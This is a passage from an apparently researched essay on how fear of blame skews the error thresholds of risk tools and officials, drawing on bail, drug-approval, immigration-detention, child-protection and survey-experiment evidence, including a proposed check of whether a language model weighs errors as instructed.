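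Leaver tested the model on American state commissions that regulated electricity companies in the 1980s. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their next job, so they should be readier to order a review of prices when a company's costs are falling. The usual theory of regulatory capture, in which companies buy favors, predicts the opposite, because a long-serving commissioner is a better investment. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. The rise was about 12 points where costs had fallen most, and there was no rise where costs had increased most. The longer terms were also associated with electricity bills about $20 a year lower for the average household. Leaver concedes that commissioners with longer terms may have had more time to learn the job, though reviews seem to have dropped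 abruptly after states shortened the terms, before any experience could have been lost.

Together, the models predict too many flags when overseers learn mainly of missed cases, and too few when they hear mainly from people wrongly flagged. Takáts's model, in which banks send the authorities too many reports of suspicious payments, is an example of the first prediction.

### Errors that leave no record

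Some errors escape overseers because nobody can record them. Police can record a crime committed by a defendant whom a court released, but nobody can record whether a detained defendant would have committed one if released. Suppose a court releases 80 defendants and detains 20, and 8 of those released offend again. Its records will contain eight mistaken releases and no mistaken detentions, although anywhere from none to all 20 of the detainees might not have offended. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for the people whom an earlier decision let through.

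The missing records raise the blame ratio. In the earlier example, 4 percent of wrongful flags surfaced. If the missing records cut that to 0.4 percent, the ratio would rise from 10 to 100 and the threshold would drop to about 1 percent.

Missing outcomes can also produce the same lopsided system when no one fears blame. A developer who tests a model on the court's records can count how many of the 72 released defendants who stayed out of trouble it would have detained, but not how many of the 20 detainees would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the developer assumes that the court was right about all 20, the test will undercount wrongful detentions, and a low threshold will seem less harmful than it is. Using the model can then reinforce the error, because a court that follows it releases fewer people and so collects less evidence that people like those it detains are safe to release.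 A low threshold in such a setting could mean either that the designers ignored wrongful detentions or that they had no way to count them all.

Which errors an organization misses depends on which cases it checks. A tax agency that audits only the people it flags learns which flags were wrong but not what fraud it missed. Random audits can uncover that fraud too. The British advances model from the first section sends staff a control sample along with its flags, which can reveal fraud among requests the model would have passed. But when staff refuse an honest person, usually nothing happens later to show the mistake. The most direct way to find out would be to pay some refused claimants anyway and see what happened. Courts can hardly run the same test by releasing defendants they believe to be dangerous.

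### Measuring the gap: American drug approval

Drug regulation has the same asymmetry. The victims of a harmful drug on the market can be identified, but the patients who would have been saved by a good drug the regulator rejected cannot. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, says these patients lie in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that this asymmetry makes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) too cautious.

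The FDA's usual standard allows a useless drug at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimate the limit that would minimize total harm to patients. Their estimate is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it. For prostate cancer it is 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard looks too lax for that disease.

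Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version of the study. They measure a disease's severity on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), by adding its deaths to the years its sufferers live with disability, suitably weighted, and dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They use this score as the harm, per patient, of rejecting a drug that works. Approving a drug that doesn't work harms patients through its side effects, and for this they use 0.07, the average severity of adverse effects from medical treatment in the United States. They assume that half of the drugs entering these trials work. Then they look for the trial size and approval threshold that minimize expected harm, including harm to patients during the trial and the harm of delaying a good drug with a long trial.

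The 2.5 percent is the chance that a useless drug passes, whereas the thresholds discussed so far apply to the chance that a given drug is useless. The study's costs connect the two. If an ineffective drug is the problem the regulator is looking for, approving one is a missed case and rejecting an effective one is a wrongful flag. The second and third columns below are calculated from the costs in the 2015 version. The last row is for a conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of passing a drug that works, and its ratio is the one that would make that design optimal.

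| Disease | Error-cost ratio | Reject if the chance that the drug is useless exceeds | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.1 | 91% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.14 | 88% | 16.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.7 | 59% | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.4 | 42% | 1.2% |
| Conventional trial (implied) | about 3 | about 25% | 2.5% |

On these figures, the conventional trial design implies that approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, the harms would justify a ratio of one-tenth, roughly thirty times lower. Of the 25 leading causes of death in the 2015 version, 20 have an optimal false-positive rate above 2.5 percent and five have one below it.

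The five are less of an exception than they look. Prostate cancer's stricter 1.2 percent goes with a trial of 2,414 patients in each arm, compared with 1,345 in the conventional trial. The larger trial can reject more ineffective drugs and still pass 98 percent of the effective ones. Judged by its implied ratio, the conventional trial is too strict even for prostate cancer.

The study's ranking of diseases is probably more reliable than its numbers, including the thirtyfold gap. The study assumes that side effects do the same harm for every drug, though cancer treatments are often far more toxic than average. It also counts the whole burden of a disease as the harm done by rejecting a drug that works, though most drugs that work relieve only part of that burden. Both assumptions make the regulator look more cautious than it may be. The assumption that half of the drugs work also matters,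 because a regulator that expected most of them to fail would want a stricter test.

Either fear of a scandal or habit could explain a standard that is too strict for deadly diseases, so the gap doesn't establish that blame caused it. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the conventional error rates came into medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where inspectors used them to test the quality of goods. A regulator applying a borrowed default would use one number for every disease, which is roughly what the FDA did. Its faster routes for drugs against serious conditions change the speed of review and the kind of evidence, but their published descriptions don't mention a different statistical threshold. The practice may now be loosening. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in January, keeps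 2.5 percent as the normal standard for conventional trials. For trials that use Bayesian methods, it would let companies propose a success threshold that weighs the loss from approving an ineffective drug against the loss from rejecting an effective one.

### Telling blame from honest valuation

Because a gap can have innocent causes, it is better to test, as in the first section, whether the balance of errors shifts when only the chance of blame changes. Suppose a newspaper campaign doubles the share of missed frauds that surface, from 20 to 40 percent. In the earlier example, the blame ratio would rise from 10 to 20 and the threshold would fall from 9 percent to under 5 percent. An agency that weighed only harms would not change its threshold, because a missed fraud costs the public the same amount whether or not it surfaces.

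An agency may also lower its threshold because a press campaign taught it that fraud does more damage than it had thought. Whether the change lasts helps to distinguish this explanation from blame. If the agency was responding to evidence of harm, it should keep the new threshold after the coverage ends, because the evidence still holds. A threshold that drifts back as attention fades suggests that the agency was responding to blame.

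Under the blame explanation, attention to the other error should also affect the threshold. An agency that has to publish its wrongful flags should raise its threshold, even though the harm to each person flagged is the same as before. The ratio should also differ between cases that are equally harmful but unequally newsworthy, and it should change when responsibility passes to a contractor who will take the criticism. Honest valuation predicts none of these effects if staffing stays the same.

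The Los Angeles police come close to such a test, with human decisions in place of an algorithm's. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes by an anti-gang squad, the department began to investigate every complaint against an officer, and it suspended or dismissed far more officers than before. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests per reported crime had fallen 40 percent by 2002. The paper's title is the officers' own name for what they were doing. In November 2002, because the backlog of complaints had grown so large, the department let commanders dismiss those they thought frivolous. By 2006 the arrest rate was back at its 1998 level.

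Crime does not seem to explain the swing, because the county sheriff's department had no similar swing, even at nine stations surrounded by the city force's territory. New information about harm is also an unlikely cause, because the 2002 change was an unpublicized administrative fix. The differences between types of crime are consistent with an explanation based on blame. Drug arrests, where there is rarely a victim to complain about an officer who drives past, fell by 44 percent in three years, while the arrest rate for the more serious crimes, which do have victims, fell by 29 percent.

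It is harder to say which balance was right. Prendergast notes that a fall in arrests can be an improvement if officers had been using excessive force to make some of them, and recorded use of force per crime rose by 35 percent after the complaints system was relaxed. But homicides in the city rose by 49 percent between 1998 and 2002 and then fell by 30 percent over three years. He is cautious about comparing homicides across the two departments' areas because they had been following different trends before the reform.

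## Experiments and surveys on blame, algorithms and defensive decisions

The example in the previous section used invented penalties for each kind of error. Researchers can estimate real ones with survey experiments. They write a short story in which an official or a doctor makes a mistake, randomly assign readers to versions that differ in one detail, and ask how much blame that person deserves. If the average answers differ by more than luck would explain, the difference must come from that detail. The method's weakness is that readers spend a few minutes on a made-up case, and their answers have no consequences for anyone.

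### Whom people blame when an algorithm errs

Some legal scholars worry that algorithms let officials avoid blame. Harry Surden imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score, so the "safer route" for the judge is to do what the algorithm recommends. If judges think this way, whoever sets the algorithm's threshold in effect decides most of their cases.

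In the first experiment in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024), about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others the judge has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows it or overrules it. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

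Readers blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale. They also blamed a judge who overruled the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 6 percent of the scale. Readers blamed the algorithm too, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. All these effects are small, between 0.16 and 0.28 of a standard deviation, and they made no difference to whether readers would vote for the judge. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

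The second experiment also suggested why following the algorithm did not protect judges from blame. Many readers thought a judge who followed it should have relied more on their own judgment. The researchers estimate that this accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame, though they warn that such estimates are fragile. Readers who trusted experts most blamed a judge who overruled the algorithm about 33 percent more than readers who trusted experts least.

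Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which Ozer and colleagues cite, suggests that judges nonetheless expect a recommendation to reduce the blame they face, and that this expectation is enough to change their decisions.

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist misses a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist misses an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient dies after treatment is delayed. The jurors' verdicts on the brain bleed depended heavily on what they had read about the AI.

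| What jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Making the same mistake as the AI helped the radiologist a little, but contradicting a correct AI did much more harm. Bernstein says this is because people tend to think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", so a radiologist who disagrees with it looks careless. He says jurors who know how often the AI errs are more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

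In a 2026 follow-up by the same team, the AI had again found the bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 mock jurors (75 percent) sided against the radiologist, according to the medical news site AJMC (2026). When the radiologist had read it twice, 74 of 140 (53 percent) did. This small change in procedure removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. It is unknown whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the problem. Bernstein told Penn State that people's perceptions of AI are changing quickly, so these percentages may not hold for long.

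These results suggest an incentive that runs against the one in fraud detection. If a hospital's AI flags every faint shadow, its radiologists must dismiss many flags, and each dismissed flag that turns out to be right is evidence for a lawsuit. Radiologists can protect themselves by following up nearly every flag, which means needless scans for healthy patients. But the hospital could also raise the AI's threshold so that there are fewer flags on record to ignore. It would then miss more disease and look better in court. The jurors didn't set any thresholds, so this is a prediction and not a finding. (The staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances are spared part of this pressure, because they don't see the model's score.)

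Lay jurors don't decide malpractice cases in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the same story to 248 German physicians, 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German adults. In the story, a doctor gives a patient with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the patient comes to harm. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale.

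When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it, by between 0.5 and 0.7 points. But a doctor who rejects that advice also departs from normal practice, so this comparison mixes two effects. A cleaner one, calculated from the published averages, is between doctors who gave the same dose. Among the Americans, the AI's support was worth about 0.4 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, for either dose. Among the German physicians it was worth nearly 0.8 points for the unusual dose and about 0.2 for the standard one, a difference small enough to be chance. For the other Germans it made a modest difference to the standard dose and almost none to the unusual one. The American result matches that of an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

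So the AI seems to protect doctors somewhat, but not judges, possibly because people see sentencing as a duty the judge can't hand over, whereas they expect doctors to use good instruments. The questions also differed, since one was about whether a decision was reasonable and the other about how much blame someone deserved. Benefit officials might resemble either doctors or judges.

The person who acts on a flag often did not set the objective. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked about blame for the AI system, its developer and the organization using it. In one of their three studies, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI classifies a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. After eight hours she either sees a doctor and gets medication, or has a heart attack and dies. The researchers also varied the AI's explanation. Some readers saw none,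 some read that the woman had no pre-existing conditions, and some read that the AI classified her as non-critical because she was a woman.

Readers blamed the hospital more when the patient died, although the AI made the same mistake in either case. Of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, the outcome accounted for about 7 percent for the hospital and about 2 percent for the developer. The sexist explanation had a larger effect on blame for the developer (6 percent) than for the hospital (2 percent). In another of the studies, 209 people read about an AI that turns down a job applicant. A sexist explanation again increased blame for the developer and for the company using the system, but blame for the AI hardly changed.

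An organization that uses AI thus gets blamed partly for luck. When it sets the threshold, it can't know which missed case will end in a death, so if it fears blame, it has reason to give any error that could end dramatically more weight than the average harm justifies. Judging by the study, it is also unlikely to be able to shift the blame to the AI.

### Whether the two errors draw different blame

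The drunk driver story covers only one kind of error, mistaken release. Ozer and colleagues could not test the opposite error, mistaken detention, because it leaves no record. The two kinds of error are easier to compare in benefit systems, because honest claimants can often prove their honesty later.

People's priorities seem to change once a mistake has happened. *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice* (Rude and Shaddy, 2024) reports six experiments with 3,484 Americans. In one, 917 people considered policies such as raising the insurance premiums of unsafe drivers. One group read that the policy would result in two mistakes, punishing people who didn't deserve it and sparing people who did, and that only one could be prevented. The other group read that both mistakes had already happened and only one could be fixed. In the first group, 47 percent chose to prevent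 the undeserved punishment, while 87 percent of the second group chose to fix it.

The result was nearly the same for rewards, such as discounts for safe drivers. The share who prioritized deserving people who missed out over undeserving people who benefited rose from 43 to 86 percent. So it doesn't seem to matter much whether people see a fraud check as punishing cheats or as deciding who gets a benefit. Rude and Shaddy's explanation is that most people find it easier to imagine being the innocent person, and that the victim becomes more vivid when the harm is real. Another of their experiments, with 565 people, supports this explanation.

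An organization sets its threshold before any errors happen, when about half the public would put catching the guilty first. If wrongful flags later become public, it may face people with very different priorities. This fits the history of England's exam algorithm, whose design attracted far less anger than its results. If an organization predicted blame well and expected wrongful flags to become public, it would give them more weight than opinion polls suggest it should. If it expected them to stay hidden, it could ignore the change in priorities without risking blame. But Rude and Shaddy asked which error to correct, not whom to blame, and people may want a mistake fixed without being angry at whoever made it.

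A survey of 2,250 Americans, which Moynihan describes in *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, comes closer to measuring an error-cost ratio. Respondents imagined that the government asked benefit applicants for fewer documents, so that 1,000 more eligible people would receive help but some ineligible people would too. On average, respondents would accept about 192 ineligible recipients.

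Moynihan presents this as a willingness to tolerate some fraud to improve access. But it also means that respondents considered one ineligible recipient as bad as about five eligible people going without. In the terms used earlier, that is an error-cost ratio of 5.2 and a threshold of about 16 percent. Respondents split almost evenly on the policy itself, with 1,021 against reducing the paperwork and 941 in favor, though Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* (2026) reports that more of the supporters were willing to pay extra taxes for their choice.

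If the survey is right, an agency with a ratio of 5 might be doing what voters want. That would look the same as blame avoidance from outside, so it is a serious rival explanation for moderately lopsided thresholds, though not for a ratio of 50. The figure of 5.2 is also uncertain, because respondents started from 1,000 eligible people and might have given a different ratio if the question had started from 1,000 ineligible ones. Losing a benefit because of paperwork is also different from being accused of fraud.

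Average public opinion may also be a poor guide to how much errors harm claimants. Dong (2024) found that people who don't claim benefits overestimate how willing claimants are to accept less accurate welfare decisions from AI in return for faster ones. A manager who has never claimed a benefit might therefore underestimate the harm of a wrongful flag even if they don't fear criticism.

Belardinelli and Lodge (2026), in *Citizen ReConnect, Cultural Biases and Administrative Burdens*, tested how 2,329 people in the UK reacted to news about each error. Half considered a plan to add requirements for claiming Universal Credit, which would keep out more ineligible people but also more eligible ones. The others considered a plan to remove the means test for Legal Aid in divorce and domestic abuse cases, which would help eligible people but also let in some wealthy people. The researchers randomly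 varied which of these consequences people read about. The table gives average approval on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Information given | Stricter Universal Credit | Easier Legal Aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.57 | 3.44 |
| One error will fall | 3.66 | 3.60 |
| The other error will rise | 3.38 | 2.94 |
| Both | 3.30 | 3.17 |

In both programs, news of a rising error lowered approval more than news of a falling error raised it. This asymmetry is consistent with negativity bias and would make an existing threshold hard to change. But only the drop to 2.94 was clearly larger than chance would explain.

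Belardinelli and Lodge conclude that people don't treat wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion differently. Their design can't establish this, because the error that rises is wrongful inclusion for Legal Aid and wrongful exclusion for Universal Credit. Approval fell by half a point when wealthy people would get Legal Aid, and by a fifth of a point when eligible people would lose Universal Credit. That gap could come from the errors, the programs, or the word "wealthy".

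Merely mentioning wrongdoing can also damage a program's reputation among the people who run it. For *The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs*, Gaduh, Hanna and Olken (2023) surveyed more than 28,000 welfare administrators and 19,000 beneficiaries in Indonesia. Mentioning corruption made the program seem less successful, by as much as distributing over 26 percent less aid would have. Auditors who announce a benefit agency's fraud total every year give the agency a similar reminder each time. Still, corruption includes theft by officials, which may anger people more than a false claim does.

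None of these studies measured blame for both missed cases and wrongful flags in the same setting. They show that people care about both errors, and that their priorities depend heavily on timing and wording. The public therefore seems unlikely to have a fixed preference between the two that an agency could measure once and build into its system.

### How often decision-makers act defensively

Public blame can distort an objective only if people inside the organization respond to it. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year were partly defensive, meaning that the manager had put self-protection ahead of what was best for the organization.

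Managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17 percent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. The problem existed at every level of the hierarchy. The true number may be higher, since few people like to admit to defensive decisions, even anonymously. Recruitment probably also kept the figure down, because each manager had to pass the invitation on to subordinates, and those who expected embarrassing answers could choose not to.

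Many of these defensive decisions were meant to protect managers from an unpleasant conversation or an angry boss, which isn't the kind of blame avoidance that matters for AI. Few of these managers seem to have been thinking about newspapers or auditors. About 300 managers gave a relevant example, and the most common kind, at 35 percent, was avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One respondent kept an unsuitable senior manager on the team until his term ended, and some of the team's services stalled for 16 months. Another 19 percent of the examples involved giving in to pressure from superiors, which led one manager to hire a weaker internal candidate.

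The survey suggests that the way a team treats mistakes matters. Managers made fewer defensive decisions if their teams could discuss problems openly and looked for the cause of an error before looking for a culprit. The correlation was −0.31, so differences in how teams treat mistakes are associated with about a tenth of the variation in defensive decisions. Elected politicians directly influenced the work of a third of the managers, but these managers were no more defensive than the rest, which does not fit well with a theory that traces blame avoidance to elections. Managers often named politics as a cause, but Artinger and colleagues suspect that some were using it as a scapegoat.

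A manager who decides defensively may also come to see the team as hostile, so a correlation can't establish which comes first. To test this, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Coping with uncertainty*, in which 315 managers in a large organization responded to scenarios. Defensive decisions became more common when team members didn't feel safe admitting mistakes and the leader also wasn't open and genuine. An open and genuine leader offset the lack of safety, but made no difference where people already felt safe. The researchers put the cost of defensive decisions at 10.8 percent of the organization's annual revenue, which they call a first estimate.

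Defensive medicine is a closer parallel to lowering a threshold. In an American survey by Studdert and colleagues, which the German study cites, 93 percent of doctors reported practicing defensively, such as by ordering scans or antibiotics that patients didn't need. Ordering a scan for a patient who is almost certainly healthy is like setting a fraud detector's threshold low, because both mean acting on a very low probability. The doctors' motive is usually fear of lawsuits, which few of the German managers thought important.

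The managers in these two studies were not choosing objectives for AI systems. A direct test would give officials the same fraud model and the same estimates of harm, and ask them to choose a threshold for flagging people. Half would be told that auditors will publish the number of frauds they miss, and half that auditors will publish the number of honest people they flag. Officials who cared only about harm would choose about the same threshold in both groups. If the first group chose 9 percent and the second 50 percent, the first would be treating a missed fraud as about ten times as bad as flagging an honest person, and the second would be treating the two as equally bad. That tenfold difference would measure the effect of blame. Even then, officials might behave differently when managing a real budget and answering to a minister. The test would also need to recruit the people who choose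 objectives for AI systems, who could be data scientists, procurement staff or senior managers.

When an organization gives a large language model its objective in writing, the model may not weigh errors in the ratio its instructions specify. To check, a tester could tell the model that one missed fraud is as bad as ten wrongful flags, then have it judge a large set of old claims whose true status is known. The model should flag a type of claim whenever more than about 9 percent of such claims are fraudulent. If it starts flagging only at 30 percent, it is treating a missed fraud as only a little over twice as bad as a wrongful flag. An official who had asked for ten to one out of fear of a scandal would then be running a more lenient system than intended, and the written instructions would mislead outsiders about how it treats claimants.

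## Court, welfare and child protection records before and after a change in blame

Administrative records can show whether officials behave differently in real cases when they face more or less blame, as long as the danger to the public stays the same. That condition is hard to meet because events that bring blame, such as a wave of fraud, often bring new danger too.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

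A change to Kentucky's bail law in 2011 comes close to meeting this condition. Within a day of an arrest, a court employee telephones a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analyzed about 131,000 of these decisions, made between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that period, a checklist gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial. The employee could tell the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

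From June 8, 2011, the new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. Judges could still require money if they gave a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The legislature was responding to a growing jail population, and it set the cut-off far from existing practice. About 90 percent of cases qualified for lenient bail under the law, but judges had been granting it in only 32 percent. A cut-off at a score of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, but the legislature set it at 14. The scores would have been the same with either cut-off, so in choosing one the legislature was judging how much each kind of error matters.

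Albright tests two theories of how a recommendation might influence a judge. The first is that it gives her information about the defendant. If so, Kentucky's recommendation should have had no effect, because it depended only on the risk level, which judges could already hear. The second is that it changes the consequences she faces for a mistake. The mistake she has to fear is releasing someone who then commits a crime, because the selective labels problem keeps needless detention hidden.

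Invented numbers can illustrate the second theory. Suppose a judge rates the blame for a released defendant's misconduct at 10 and the downside of jailing someone at 1, and that half of the defendants who face money bail stay in jail. Demanding money then has an average downside of 0.5 for her, while lenient bail has an average downside of 10 times the chance of misconduct, so she will demand money whenever that chance is above 5 percent. If pointing to the legislature's recommendation halves the blame, her threshold rises to 10 percent and more defendants go home. Her treatment of high-risk defendants should stay the same.

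The first of Albright's two designs, differences-in-differences, compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. If judges had become more lenient for some general reason, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but they did not. For the other defendants, the rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, an increase of about 50 percent, and it rose at every score from 0 to 13.

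The second design focuses on defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is barely less risky than someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the score of 13 came with a recommendation. The label also changes from moderate to high at 14, and felony convictions become more common there, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the earlier gap in lenient bail from the later one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities.

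| Boundary | What changes there after the law | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | Label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so a difference of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 percent.

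Both estimates may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and some may have been hearing it for the first time. The lower boundary in the table helps to correct for this. Only the label changes there, so if judges had always used the labels, the gap should have been the same before and after the law. The earlier gap was 80 percent of the later one, which suggests that judges had been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, Albright attributes an increase of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation alone. That figure applies to defendants near the cut-off, whereas the 50 percent covers everyone with a low or moderate score, so the two aren't directly comparable.

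A further check uses people arrested for misdemeanors who had a risk score of zero. A judge who knows that the charge is minor and the record is clean learns nothing more from the words "low risk". The share of these defendants given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

The danger defendants posed doesn't seem to have changed when the law did. The checklist stayed the same, and Albright excluded offenses for which the law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests. The study's main weakness is that it covers less than three months before the law changed, because the state had revised the checklist that March.

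Albright infers the role of blame but does not measure it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes her explanation that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The records make it very unlikely that the recommendation influenced judges only by conveying a prediction. But judges might also have followed it out of respect for the legislature, because they disliked having to give a reason, or because the law persuaded them that jail did more harm than they had thought. A better test would compare crimes that would make the news with equally serious ones that wouldn't.

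If the judges were relying on the recommendation to protect them from blame, they may have been mistaken, as the experiments in the previous section suggest. But a statute also backed the recommendation, and voters may find it easier to blame a legislature than a piece of software.

### What practitioners in Wisconsin said

Interviews with people who use such tools give less support to the blame explanation. In *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) studied Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where courts and prosecutors use COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment with 137 questions. They expected blame to matter a great deal, but none of the practitioners they interviewed gave it as a reason for relying on the scores. The practitioners talked about having better information, and one compared sentencing without the tool to throwing darts.

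The interviewees did say that prosecutors had become more willing to defer charges against people caught selling marijuana for the first time, if the tool rated them low risk. Less blame could explain this shift, but so could better information, because interviewees said they had previously known little about who was in the county's jail. Kentucky's judges already had risk levels when the recommendations arrived. The two studies can therefore both be right, since information may explain more of the change in Wisconsin and the recommendation itself more of the change in Kentucky.

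Six interviews are also weak evidence that a motive is absent. Hartmann and Wenzelburger did not ask about blame directly, because the subject is sensitive, and they concede that interviewees may have chosen not to mention it. The county had also applied to join a national program promoting these methods, so its officials probably favored them more than most. Some of their remarks could fit either explanation. One interviewee said that a lawyer who hasn't had a COMPAS assessment done had "better have a reason" to give the judge. The judge might want good information, or she might want a record showing that she followed the procedure.

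### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software since 2012 to recommend which of the migrants it arrests should stay in detention. Until ICE changed the software on June 5, 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. Afterward it could no longer recommend release, and it referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

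Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before the change with those just after. The share of people whom officers released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Officers disagreed with the tool slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they tried to release someone against its recommendation.

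The migrants are very unlikely to have become more dangerous overnight, so danger doesn't explain the fall. There is also little sign that fear of a scandal prompted the agency to change the tool. Hausman treats the change as a policy decision to detain more people, carried out through software. Evans and Koulish, the first outside researchers to obtain the algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that political preferences drove its recommendations more than risk did. The trend had also begun earlier. According to The Intercept (2020), the agency removed the tool's option to recommend bond in 2015. A government that openly wants more detention is not avoiding blame, and one that gives little weight to migrants' liberty fits the rival explanation of indifference.

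Whatever the motive, the new objective was extreme. A tool that recommends detention however low the risk has a threshold of zero, and no finite error-cost ratio would justify that. (The remaining referrals to supervisors softened this a little.)

Blame may be more relevant to the officers who used the tool. Before the change, they overrode more than half of its recommendations to release people but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. This pattern would make sense if releasing the wrong person could damage an officer's career but detaining the wrong person could not. It would also make sense if officers favored detention or thought their supervisors did. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence could explain why they deferred to the tool more than judges do. He can't separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of changes the agency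 made to the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, a problem that Albright largely avoided in Kentucky.

Hausman cites research on a New York police rule that gave officers more reason to avoid the opposite error, an unjustified stop. After the department required officers to document street stops more fully, they made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. Fear of criticism for a bad stop would have that effect, but extra paperwork might also discourage the least promising stops, even if nobody read it.

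### Decisions after a notorious case

The best-known examples of officials becoming more cautious after a scandal come from child protection. Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old whom the British press called Baby P, died in London in August 2007 after months of abuse, although social workers and doctors had seen him many times. The public learned the full story only when a trial ended in November 2008. Weeks later the responsible minister removed the local head of children's services. Applications to take children into care then rose sharply across England and stayed high for years.

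The death came 15 months before the publicity, so a sudden increase in abuse is unlikely to have caused the first jump. The later figures are harder to interpret. A recession was deepening that winter and may have put more children at risk. Councils may also have learned that they had been leaving children in neglectful homes for too long. A lasting rise fits both explanations, but watching a senior official lose her job might also have frightened her colleagues for years. The number of applications doesn't show how many removals were unnecessary, because nobody can observe how a removed child would have fared at home. The same gap affects the records used to build child welfare screening tools, which the next section covers.

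Bail decisions allow a closer test because researchers can compare a judge's decisions before and after an alarming case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city on the American East Coast where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation but often override it. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. After hearing a case in which a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent offense, these judges became much more likely to detain other defendants who looked low-risk. Misconduct rates did not detectably change.

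One defendant's arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant, so the danger had not changed here. Blame is one possible explanation for the judges' response, and Albright suggests that the arrest may have drawn more public scrutiny to lenient judges. Angelova and colleagues interpret the response as an overreaction to a vivid event, partly because the effect was strongest for defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for violent crime. The more skilled judges reacted less, which fits either account. Although skilled judges can end up in the newspapers too, in Leaver's model of reputation, described earlier, weak decision-makers are the ones who distort their decisions to avoid exposure.

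### California's suspended unemployment claims

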